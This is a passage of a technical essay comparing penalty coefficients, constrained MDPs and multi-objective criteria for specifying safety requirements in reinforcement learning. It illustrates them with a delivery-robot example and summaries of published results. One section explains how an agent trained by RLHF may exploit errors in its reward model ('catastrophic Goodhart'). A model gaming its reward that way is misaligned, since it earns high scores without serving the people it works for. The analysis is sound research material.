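This function is concave on the interval, so its minimum is at one end. Its value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. A coefficient below 1 therefore puts the minimum at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ is far above the limit, and a coefficient above 1 puts it at $x = 0$, where $\cos x$ has its worst value. The Lagrange multiplier at the true solution is 0.75, but with that coefficient the function equals 1.25 at the solution and 0.75 at $x = \pi/2$. With a coefficient of exactly 1, the function equals 1 at both ends and 1.4 at the solution.

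For unrestricted policies in a CMDP, this can't happen, because the highest expected return is a concave function of the budget. The example matters for agents that can't use every mixture of policies, either because the designer forbids randomisation or because a neural network can represent only some policies. It also matters elsewhere in deep learning, where training usually produces one model rather than a random choice among several. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that penalties are sound for convex problems if the designer knows the right coefficients. For other problems, the designer would have to know the trade-off curve near the required level to rule out a dent, and finding that part of the curve means solving the constrained problem.

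An adjustable multiplier does not always work either. On the cosine example, the simplest adjustment method fails to converge, but a version that damps the adjustments found the right $x$ at every level that Ramirez and colleagues tested.

### Breaking ties with an entropy bonus

Ties are fragile, and a small change to the objective can remove them. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, usually to keep the agent exploring. The robot then maximises

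$$\sum_i p_i\,(r_i - \lambda c_i) - T \sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of route $i$ and the temperature $T$ sets the size of the bonus. This function has a single maximum, at which the probability of each route is proportional to $\exp\bigl((r_i - \lambda c_i)/T\bigr)$. With only Slow and Fast available, the probability of Fast is

$$p_F = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl((0.1\lambda - 6)/T\bigr)}.$$

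At a temperature of 1, the robot no longer jumps from one route to the other as the coefficient passes 60:

| $\lambda$ | Probability of Fast | Expected collisions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 70 | 0.27 | 0.027 |

A coefficient of about 64 therefore gives the 40/60 mixture, and no other policy has the same score, which answers the objection about ties. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues themselves note that the optimal policy is easy to recover when the Lagrangian has only one maximiser.

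However, if Middle is also available, the robot takes it in 17 per cent of episodes because the bonus rewards variety. The expected number of collisions is still 0.04, since Middle has the same number as the mixture it replaces, but the expected reward falls from 6.4 to about 6.25. A lower temperature nearly eliminates this loss but makes the robot's choices more sensitive to the coefficient. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot hardly ever takes Middle, but raising the coefficient from the right value, 60.4, to 61 lowers the share of Fast to 27 per cent.

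With an entropy bonus, the designer also still has to work out the coefficient. The value of 64 comes from a formula that uses the rewards and collision rates of both routes. If customers along Fast started paying more, so that its reward rose from 10 to 11, a robot trained with the same coefficient would take Fast 64 per cent of the time and average 0.064 collisions per episode. A robot trained with a budget of 0.04 instead would still take Fast 40 per cent of the time. And because the bonus works by breaking ties, it can't make a route such as Middle the best choice when the robot has to keep to one route.

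### When a large penalty is enough

A designer who wants no collisions at all needs no precision, since any coefficient above 60 makes the robot take Slow every time. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general version of this for systems whose actions have certain outcomes and whose designers want to avoid a set of failure states for ever. The argument runs as follows:

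1. From some states, the agent can avoid failure for ever if it acts well. From all others, failure is inevitable even if it has not happened yet, like a robot that has just driven off a shelf and is still in the air.
2. Suppose that an inevitable failure always arrives within $T_f$ steps. A penalty $p$ for failing then lowers the value of every doomed state by at least $\gamma^{T_f} p$.
3. The penalty does not lower the value of the other states below what the best safe policy earns there, because that policy never fails and never pays.
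4. For a large enough $p$, entering a doomed state is therefore never worthwhile. The best policy for the penalised reward avoids failure wherever possible, and it earns as much as any policy that does so.

The designer only has to set the penalty above a threshold, because raising it further does not change the best policy. The threshold may be high if failure is slow to arrive. Massiani and colleagues' formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, which is about 165 for a discount factor of 0.6 and a delay of ten steps. The threshold also depends on the reward. In a simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, they gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step near the target distance, whatever its speed. A satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect reward on its way past the target, so they had to raise the penalty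 to 111. When they rewarded the agent only for reaching the target and remaining there, any positive penalty was enough.

The same paper warns against using this result when the designer tolerates some risk. In its example, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or take an action that earns a reward but leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01, so the agent should take the risky action 10 per cent of the time. A penalty of 10 is the only one that makes this policy among the best, but with that penalty every probability of taking the risky action, from 0 to 1, scores the same. A limit of zero is different because it applies to each run separately, so the agent can treat unsafe actions as unavailable and solve an ordinary MDP with the rest.

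The guarantee also requires that failure can be avoided with certainty. Suppose Slow had a 0.001 chance of a collision, and the robot could also stay at the depot for a reward of zero. A coefficient above 4,000 would then keep it at the depot permanently, so a larger penalty could do harm. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to hurt performance in such cases and suggest a limit on risk instead. They also leave open whether the result holds for neural networks, where lowering the value of unsafe states may also lower the value of safe ones.

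### Finding a coefficient by trial and error

In practice, designers rarely know the rewards and costs well enough to calculate a coefficient, so they train with one value, look at the result and try another. In an early comparison, Achiam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. In their Ant-Circle task, the robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a coefficient of 1, the robot ran for reward and accumulated very high costs. With 5, it kept costs to a minimum and never learned to earn reward. Their constrained method, which recalculates the penalty at every update, approximately met the cost limit.

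This looks like the jump at 60 in the delivery example, but there is another possible explanation. A robot that receives a large penalty for every mistake may stop moving before it learns to run, even if running well inside the zone would score higher than standing still. The experiment also included no coefficients between 1 and 5, so it shows that the robot is sensitive to the coefficient but doesn't show that every coefficient fails.

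Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested whether a coefficient that suits one robot also suits another. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping the average torque of their motors below 25 per cent, using fixed coefficients of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100 and a method that adjusts the coefficient during training. For the value of 0.1 and the adaptive method, they report these results:

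| Robot | Torque, fixed at 0.1 | Reward, fixed at 0.1 | Torque, adaptive | Reward, adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swimmer | 32.8% | 16.5 | 24% | 72.7 |
| Walker | 13.6% | 823.5 | 25.2% | 591.6 |
| Hopper | 15.7% | 865.9 | 26% | 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.5% | 1151.8 | 24.3% | 606.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1547.1 |
| Ant | 16.6% | 1012.2 | 15.2% | 1031.5 |

The same coefficient left two robots above the limit, made the half-cheetah useless and suited the ant fairly well. But adjusting the coefficient had mixed results. Three of the six adaptive robots ended slightly above 25 per cent. The walker did best with no penalty, using 24.6 per cent of its torque and earning a reward of 3364.1, more than five times that of the adaptive version. The humanoid used more torque with a coefficient of 100 than with none, which no exact maximiser would do, so some of the differences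 must come from imperfect learning. The four coefficients were also very far apart.

Ramirez and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a much simpler problem without reinforcement learning. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required it to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Since only half the points belong to class 0, this requirement conflicts with accuracy. They used each of 20 values between 0 and 100 as a fixed penalty coefficient in one set of runs and as the dual step size in another. The dual step size determines how quickly an algorithm changes the multiplier when the model misses its target.

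None of the 20 penalty coefficients brought the average probability within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave probabilities of 50 to 54 per cent. The next, 2.15, overshot to 75 per cent and reduced accuracy to 74 per cent, and the largest raised the probability above 99 per cent. When the same 20 values were used as step sizes for updating the multiplier, 15 runs met the target, with an accuracy of 84 per cent. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly for the length of the run.

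Ramirez and colleagues note that a finer grid might well contain a good coefficient somewhere between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled at 1.83 in nearly all their successful runs, which suggests where to look. The experiment is therefore evidence that a good coefficient takes effort to find, not that none exists. A coefficient determines where training ends up, and the range of acceptable values may be very narrow, whereas many step sizes will do because they affect how fast the algorithm reaches the target.

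In their other experiment, they measured this effort in training runs. They wanted a neural network that used at most half of its connections, to within one percentage point. They started with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5 and 25.3 per cent of the connections in use, and repeatedly tried a value between the two closest so far. They needed seven complete training runs to reach 50.5 per cent, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one run that takes less than 2 per cent longer. Overshooting did little harm, because accuracy on the training data stayed between 99.96 and 100 per cent. The search succeeded because the number of connections in use fell gradually as the coefficient rose. On the delivery robot without an entropy bonus, the same search would approach a coefficient of 60 and never find a policy with 0.04 collisions.

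### Who can tell when a requirement has changed?

Suppose that a designer does find a coefficient that produces the right behaviour. Ramirez and colleagues still object to using it for a strict requirement, because it makes the designer less accountable. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Some requirements are not negotiable. An example is a rule that a language model must not produce unsafe responses.
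2. A constraint states the level that the model has to meet. "The model meets this level" is either true or false, so other people can check it, report it and dispute it.
3. A penalised objective contains no such level. The level that the model reaches is a by-product of the coefficient.
4. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement just as raising a limit does, but it looks like routine tuning.
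5. A designer who uses a penalty can therefore weaken a requirement without anyone noticing, perhaps including the designer.

The effect in step 4 can be large, as the delivery robot example shows. Anyone who raises the budget from 0.04 to 0.10 can see that it permits 2.5 times as many collisions. Lowering the coefficient from 61 to 59 looks like a minor adjustment, but it takes the robot from no collisions to 100 per thousand episodes.

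The weakest part of the argument is the move from step 3 to step 5. A company can train with a penalty, publish a maximum collision rate and test the finished robot against it. The public commitment and the test then provide accountability, however the robot was trained. Ramirez and colleagues accept that people can still measure the level a penalised model reaches, but reply that the formulation includes nothing to compare it with. The argument is therefore about defaults, because a constraint requires the designer to write down a number before training starts, while a designer using a penalty may never do so. Even with a written budget, a designer can quietly relax it by changing what counts as a cost or by discounting late collisions.

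Ramirez and colleagues also discuss several counterarguments. One is that penalties are practical because they need only one loss function and the usual training software, without multipliers that may oscillate. They reply that simple constrained methods can use most of the same software, with little extra computation per run. Another is that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They agree when the designer only wants an acceptable trade-off, but not when the model has to comply. They also concede that constrained training can be unstable, and that a model may meet a limit on its training data but exceed it in use. Penalties have the second problem too, because they rely on the same data.

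The counterargument they accept most fully is that many quantities reflect preferences rather than requirements. Someone may want a robot to use less electricity or a model to have smaller weights without having a maximum in mind. A hard limit of 100 units would then accept 99 and reject 101, even though the person has no reason to treat them so differently. They recommend penalties for such preferences and constraints for requirements with a meaningful threshold.

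For the delivery robot, the choice between a fixed penalty and a budget depends on what the robot might hit. If it only bumps into traffic cones, and each bump causes damage worth 30 units of reward, then 30 is the correct coefficient and the designer doesn't need a budget. Fast scores $10 - 0.10 \times 30 = 7$ after subtracting the damage, Slow scores 4, and the robot should take Fast every time. A budget of 0.04 would rule that out and lower the robot's score. If the robot may hit people, the designer probably has no defensible exchange rate between injuries and deliveries, but may well have a maximum collision rate from a regulator or from the record of human couriers. A budget is then the better choice, because the designer can use that rate directly instead of guessing a coefficient.

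### Penalties on distance from a reference policy

The penalty in a regularised reward doesn't have to be a measure of harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, the reward comes from a model that has learned to predict people's judgements. This reward model always has some errors, and an agent that maximises its score may exploit them. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the chatbot before this stage of training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

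$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours actions that were rare before. If the reference policy picks all actions equally often, the KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

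A KL penalty needs no definition of harm, so it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Suppose the reference robot takes Slow in 80 per cent of episodes and each of the other routes in 10 per cent, which gives 0.014 collisions per episode. A new policy that moves 20 percentage points from Slow to Fast has a divergence of 0.157 and 0.034 collisions per episode. Moving the same 20 points from Slow to Middle gives the same divergence but only 0.022 collisions. With a poor reference, the penalty can favour the more harmful policy. If the reference robot always takes Fast, copying it gives zero divergence and 2.5 times the permitted number of collisions, while switching to Slow gives infinite divergence.

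Limiting divergence does limit harm in a weaker sense. If costs are bounded and the reference policy is known to be safe, a policy that stays close enough to it can't be much more dangerous. For a single choice, the expected cost can rise by at most the range of possible costs times $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. In the example, this bound is $0.10 \times 0.28 = 0.028$ collisions, and the actual increase with more trips on Fast is 0.020.

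Over long tasks, small differences can add up. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how much the expected discounted cost can rise from one policy to another. One part of it estimates the change from the states that the old policy visits. The other part allows for the new policy visiting different states, and equals

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}}.$$

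Here $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence over the states that the old policy visits. The number $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and an average divergence of 0.02, this part of the limit alone is 198. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the limit is uninformative. It is useful only for very small changes to the policy, and Achiam and colleagues use it for such changes in their algorithm.

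Capping the divergence is a poor way to control rare harms, even for a single choice. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million replies, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The harm is now 10,000 times as frequent, but the divergence need only be about 0.08. To guarantee by divergence alone that the answer appears at most once in 100,000 replies, the developer would have to cap the divergence at about 0.000014, which would leave almost no room to learn anything else. A cost budget could set the limit of one in 100,000 directly, if the developer can reliably recognise the answer.

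A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the divergence but doesn't cap the divergence, so a large enough error in the reward model can outweigh the penalty. If the reward model mistakenly gave the dangerous answer a score of 10,000, producing it once in a hundred replies would add about 100 to the average reward. The penalty would outweigh that gain only if its coefficient were above roughly 1,200.

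How often such errors occur depends on the tails of their distribution. If the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size, the error is light-tailed. Larger errors are then so rare under the reference policy that seeking them out costs a lot of divergence. If the probability falls more slowly, the error is heavy-tailed, and the gain from ever larger errors outpaces the cost in divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results for both cases. With light-tailed error, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. With heavy-tailed error, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model before training, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

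"Catastrophic" here means that higher reward no longer brings greater usefulness. A policy with this problem may be only as useful as the old model, and it does damage only if the outputs with inflated scores are themselves harmful. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so their result is a warning about future sources of reward rather than the models they tested. They take this risk seriously because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

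A cost budget limits harms that somebody has identified and can measure, even if the reference policy already causes them. A KL penalty discourages any behaviour that is unusual for the reference policy, including harms that nobody thought to list. Developers can use both together, with the KL penalty inside the reward and the budget as a separate constraint.

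## Multi-objective designs: weights, orderings and thresholds

A cost budget keeps reward and cost separate but fixes how the agent must trade one for the other, whereas multi-objective reinforcement learning leaves that rule open at first. At each step the agent receives a reward vector with one number per objective, so a policy has a list of expected totals instead of a single expected return. For the delivery robot, these totals are (4, 0) for Slow, (5.5, −0.04) for Middle and (10, −0.10) for Fast. The first number is the expected reward and the second is minus the expected number of collisions, so higher is better for both.

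### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. A designer who wants more of every objective can choose from the front alone, but Pareto dominance doesn't rank the policies on it.

If the robot has to keep to one route, all three routes are on the front. Middle earns more than Slow and has fewer collisions than Fast, so neither dominates it. But the comparison of penalty coefficients showed that no weighted sum of reward and collisions selects Middle. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a general weakness of weighted sums. Some undominated policies, like Middle, lie in concave regions (dents) of the front, and no set of weights selects them. A designer who looked for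 compromises by trying many weights would therefore not find Middle.

Randomising between Slow and Fast removes the dent, making the front the straight line between them. The mixture with 40 per cent Fast dominates Middle because it earns more with the same number of collisions. The mixture with 25 per cent Fast also dominates Middle, because it earns the same 5.5 with 0.025 collisions. Every mixture between those two dominates Middle as well.

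Other finite discounted problems have no dents either if policies may randomise, because the best return is then a concave function of the budget. The objection about concave regions therefore applies when policies must be deterministic, or when the designer cares about something other than expected totals. With randomised policies, the remaining problem with weighted sums is ties between policies, as it is with fixed penalties.

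### Average totals or the total of each episode?

A utility function $u$ turns a list of totals into one number, which is a more general form of scalarisation than a weighted sum. The designer can apply it before or after averaging over episodes. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the list of totals in a single episode, the two criteria are

$$\text{SER: } u\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{G}]\bigr), \qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[u(\mathbf{G})\bigr].$$

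SER stands for scalarised expected returns and ESR for expected scalarised returns. They are equal for a weighted sum but can favour different policies for other utility functions.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a two-step example. On the first step, one of two objectives, chosen at random, receives 4 units of reward. On the second, the agent chooses which objective receives another 4. The utility is the smaller of the two totals, so it favours an even split. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has expected totals of (4, 4), which gives an SER of 4. But half of its episodes end with 8 units for one objective and none for the other, so its ESR is only 2. An agent that remembers which objective received the first reward and chooses the other ends every episode with (4, 4), so it scores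 4 on both criteria.

A policy can Pareto-dominate another in expected totals and still be the wrong choice for a designer who cares about single episodes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy's expected totals are 1.5 times as high as another's on both objectives, yet the first policy's utility is zero in every episode.

The right criterion depends on who experiences the outcomes. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends SER when the agent will run many times and the user's utility depends on the average outcome. ESR fits medical treatment because each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average patient's. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses this example.

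A cost budget is a case of SER. Its utility function is

$$u(J_r, J_c) = \begin{cases} J_r & \text{if } J_c \le d,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

applied to expected totals. Applying the same function to single episodes would change the robot's task completely. An episode has either no collision or one, so every episode with a collision would exceed a limit of 0.04, and the robot would have to take Slow every time. Suppose the designer softened this by subtracting a finite amount $K$ from the utility of each episode with a collision. The expected utility would then be $J_r - K J_c$, which is just a fixed penalty with coefficient $K$.

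*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third possibility, applying the utility function to the reward vector at each step and adding up the results. This suits hazards that depend on conditions occurring at the same moment, such as driving fast while close to a pedestrian.

ESR is also harder to optimise. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that many learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A non-linear utility of summed rewards doesn't split this way.

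### Lexicographic and thresholded orderings

A designer can also rank the objectives by importance. This lexicographic ordering compares policies on the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the robot always takes Slow, because no amount of reward makes up for even the smallest increase in expected collisions.

A thresholded lexicographic ordering is less extreme, because the first objective stops mattering once it reaches a threshold. Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* defines a two-objective version called ConSat. It ranks every policy that meets the threshold above every policy that misses it. It then ranks the policies that meet the threshold by the second objective, and those that miss it by how close they come.

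ConSat and a CMDP differ only when no policy is within the budget. Suppose ice adds 0.05 to the collision rate of every route, so that even Slow exceeds the budget of 0.04. The table compares the rules in this case, in the usual case, and with a budget of 0.20.

| Rule | Budget 0.04 | Budget 0.04, icy roads | Budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP | 40% Fast, 60% Slow | No solution | Fast |
| Thresholded lexicographic | 40% Fast, 60% Slow | Slow | Fast |
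| Lexicographic, collisions first | Slow | Slow | Slow |

On icy roads, the thresholded ordering has the advantage that it still gives the robot an instruction, but it doesn't alert anyone that the robot now exceeds its budget. Reward also plays no part in the choice. The ordering would select Slow, with 0.05 collisions and a reward of 4, over a route with 0.051 collisions and a reward of 10. The CMDP has no solution here, so the decision falls to the designer, who may prefer to keep the robot at the depot.

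With a budget of 0.20, Fast uses only half of it, and the thresholded ordering, like the CMDP, does not favor policies for staying further below the budget. Adding a third level that prefers fewer collisions among policies with equal rewards corrects this without reducing reward.

Skalse and Abate list two further rules, MaxMin and MaxSat. MaxMin maximises the lowest-scoring objective, so its choice depends on the units. If the designer scores safety as minus the number of collisions, safety is always below the robot's reward, so MaxMin ignores reward and selects Slow. If the designer instead scores safety as the number of collision-free episodes out of ten, the lower score is 4 for Slow and 9 for Fast, so MaxMin selects Fast. MaxSat counts how many thresholds a policy meets. With a minimum reward of 5 and a maximum of 0.04 collisions, it rates Middle and the 40/60 mixture as equal, although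 the mixture dominates Middle.

### The dispute over a single reward

All these rules assume that designers sometimes need more than one reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) take the opposite position, though their main claim is about intelligence rather than safety requirements. They propose that abilities such as perception, language and planning arise because an agent needs them to maximise reward in a rich environment. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. In a footnote they separate this claim from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal. But they also write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that multi-objective learning is a specialised problem whose solutions do not usually generalise,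 whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward may be sufficient for some abilities, such as imitation, and dispute most of the rest. Besides the concave regions, they have three main objections:

1. A single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a lexicographic ordering.
2. An agent that has only ever observed one combined reward can't adapt quickly when the designer's preferences change. An agent that observes the objectives separately can learn about all of them, including those that don't matter yet.
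3. Multi-objective learning is the more general problem, since one reward is the special case of a vector with one entry.

As further evidence, they note that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, and that hunger can wait for hours while pain needs an immediate response. This evidence is the weakest part of their case, because a single reward can depend on the animal's state and give pain a large weight only when it occurs.

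The third objection is right that a multi-objective agent also maximises one number once the designer has chosen a utility function. This doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether that number must be an expected sum of rewards that each depend only on the current step. Standard learning algorithms need such a sum, and a cost budget doesn't fit that form.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain why it is awkward to express a threshold through a single reward. An agent may reach a threshold and later fall below it again, so nobody can calculate the utility until the episode ends. Some outside system has to keep separate totals, and the agent receives zero reward on every step but the last, which makes it hard to learn which actions helped. This approach also limits each episode rather than the average over episodes.

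Their deeper concern is safety. They compare the pebble collector to the "paper-clip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that sacrifices everything else to a trivial goal, and they want separate objectives for safety, law and social norms. Silver and colleagues use the same agent to illustrate how abilities could emerge. Both views could be right, because a single reward might be enough to produce an intelligent agent and still be a poor way to specify what the agent should do.

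### Which goals can a single reward express?

Three papers prove theorems about part of the dispute. Each defines "goal" precisely and examines when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express such a goal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, considers three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It proves that some goals of each kind can't be expressed by any Markov reward. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. Similarly, suppose a robot meets two pedestrians on every trip and may pass both on the left or both on the right, but must not switch sides. The two acceptable policies together include one left pass and one right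 pass for each pedestrian, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total reward. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

This failure is narrow, because a reward can penalise switching if the state includes the side on which the robot passed the first pedestrian. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists for the given states.

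Skalse and Abate require more of a reward, which in their view expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies correctly. They argue that learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank the imperfect ones correctly. They prove that a single Markov reward can do this only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives. No such reward can therefore express ConSat, except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets. For the delivery robot, every policy meets a budget of 0.10, so the reward alone gives the right ranking. A budget of zero is also degenerate, since the ranking then depends only on collisions. For budgets in between, no single Markov reward ranks all the policies correctly.

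Skalse and Abate show, however, that if the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, such a reward exists for any deterministic, memoryless policy. For example, a reward of 1 for taking Middle and 0 for the other routes makes Middle the best choice, which no weighted sum of the original objectives can do. But the designer has to know the right policy before writing such a reward, and no reward can make the 40/60 mixture the only optimal policy.

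The limit extends well beyond budgets. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no reward that stays fixed over time can express convex MDPs, a class of problems that includes CMDPs. The goals in these problems are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action.

### Which axioms does a budget break?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything that the agent observes and does. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

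- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable.
- Transitivity: preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: a preference for $A$ over $B$ survives when the same chance of $C$ replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Roughly, the fifth axiom is that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor.

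Bowling and colleagues use an environment with four possible histories to show that a CMDP can break both independence and continuity. The delivery robot with a budget of 0.04 also breaks both. For independence, let $A$ be Middle, $B$ be Fast and $C$ be Slow. Middle is better than Fast, because Fast exceeds the budget. When Slow replaces 60 per cent of each, both mixtures are within the budget and the preference reverses, because the mixture with Middle earns $0.4 \times 5.5 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.6$ and the mixture with Fast earns 6.4.

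The 40/60 policy is better than Slow and Fast is worse, so continuity requires some mixture of the 40/60 policy and Fast to be exactly as good as Slow. But adding any share of Fast to the 40/60 policy exceeds the budget and makes the mixture worse than Slow, so no mixture equals Slow. A lexicographic ordering violates only continuity. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner obtained a theory of vector-valued utility in 1953 by dropping that axiom.

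### Is breaking independence a defect?

The case for independence is that outcomes that don't happen should not matter. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. A budget violates independence. Once the robot draws Fast, the 60 per cent chance of Slow no longer matters to that trip, yet the trip was acceptable only because of that chance. If the designer applied the budget again after the draw, the robot would have to draw a second time and would take Fast in only 16 per cent of episodes, and a third draw would reduce this to 6.4 per cent. The designer has to stop after the first draw to get the policy that is optimal under the budget.

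One can defend the budget by pointing out that the robot makes many trips. Over 1,000 episodes, it takes Fast about 400 times and Slow about 600 times, causing about 40 collisions in total. Whether one more trip on Fast is acceptable depends on the other trips, just as whether a taxi is affordable depends on what else the passenger has bought. The intuition about the apple and the chocolate doesn't apply here because they don't draw on a shared allowance.

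This reply works only if there is a reason for a shared allowance. If every collision does the same harm, the 41st is no worse than the 40th, and a designer who cared only about harm and deliveries would trade one for the other at a fixed exchange rate. Breaking independence is then a defect, because the budget misrepresents what the designer values. It isn't a defect if exceeding the limit has consequences of its own, such as the company losing its licence. A budget can also be reasonable for a designer who doesn't trust any exchange rate, but as a precaution rather than a description of how bad collisions are.

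The break in continuity is harder to defend as a description of values. A policy with 0.0401 expected collisions ranks below Slow even if it earns a reward of 1,000, although reliably distinguishing 0.0401 from 0.04 would take about 15 million test episodes. Any strict limit has this problem, and designers accept it because other people can check a strict limit.

### When separate objectives are worth the trouble

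Keeping the objectives separate is most useful when nobody knows the right trade-off during training. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the agent may then have to find a set of policies, each optimal for a different version of the utility function. For the delivery robot, the two policies Slow and Fast are enough. A city that bought the robot could choose any collision rate from 0 to 0.10 by mixing them, and could change the rate later without retraining. An agent trained only for a budget of 0.04 would not give the city that choice, though designers can also train policies for many budgets at once.

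A set of policies also helps when no threshold is defensible. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity. Ministers would struggle to justify a maximum number of infections in advance, but they could compare the predicted results of several policies. On the robot's front, the operator would see that each collision avoided reduces the reward by 60 units, and could ask whether that is too much. If people already accept a threshold, the comparison adds little, and it lets the operator choose a higher collision rate without having to defend it.

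Computing many policies takes more work than computing one, and Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that the extra work grows with the number of objectives. When they wrote, multi-objective research made up less than 1 per cent of reinforcement learning research, and its software was less mature.

Another drawback appears only after training. In the example with two payments, the agent needs a record of which objective received the first payment. This is usually provided by an augmented state, which adds the rewards accumulated so far to the ordinary state. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent therefore needs its reward signals after deployment even if it has stopped learning, unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy. Earlier research had overlooked this. It matters for robots because their designers may measure rewards in the laboratory with thermal cameras, motion-capture systems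 or accelerometers that are not available elsewhere. If a reward sensor fails, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even if it can still detect its location.

Some multi-objective agents don't need to track their accumulated reward. It adds no information if it is the same every time the agent reaches a given state, as in a fully deterministic environment. An agent in a CMDP with discounted costs doesn't need to track it either, because some memoryless policy is always optimal. For the same reason, an agent under SER needs an augmented state only if it is not allowed to randomise. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which keeps adjusting the weights during operation, does need a continuing signal, because the agent has to track which requirements it is neglecting.

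Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing signals with a reward model, which predicts each reward from the agent's states and actions. For ESR, this doesn't work if the designer just connects the model to an agent trained on real rewards. In the example, the model can't determine which objective received the first reward, so it predicts the average, (2, 2). That value never occurred in training, and any choice the agent makes will be wrong half the time, for an average utility of 2. An extended version of the example adds a safe alternative that always gives (3, 3). Without real rewards, the safe alternative is the better choice, with a utility of 3, but an agent trained on real rewards would have learned to avoid it because it could score 4. The designer therefore has to decide before training whether the deployed agent will observe its rewards and, if it won't, train it with the reward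 model from the start.

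## What a limit on average cost leaves open

Suppose that training is over, late costs count as much as early ones, and the robot's policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.04. The policy then meets the budget, but the budget limits only the average cost, and very different patterns of harm can have the same average.

### Rare disasters

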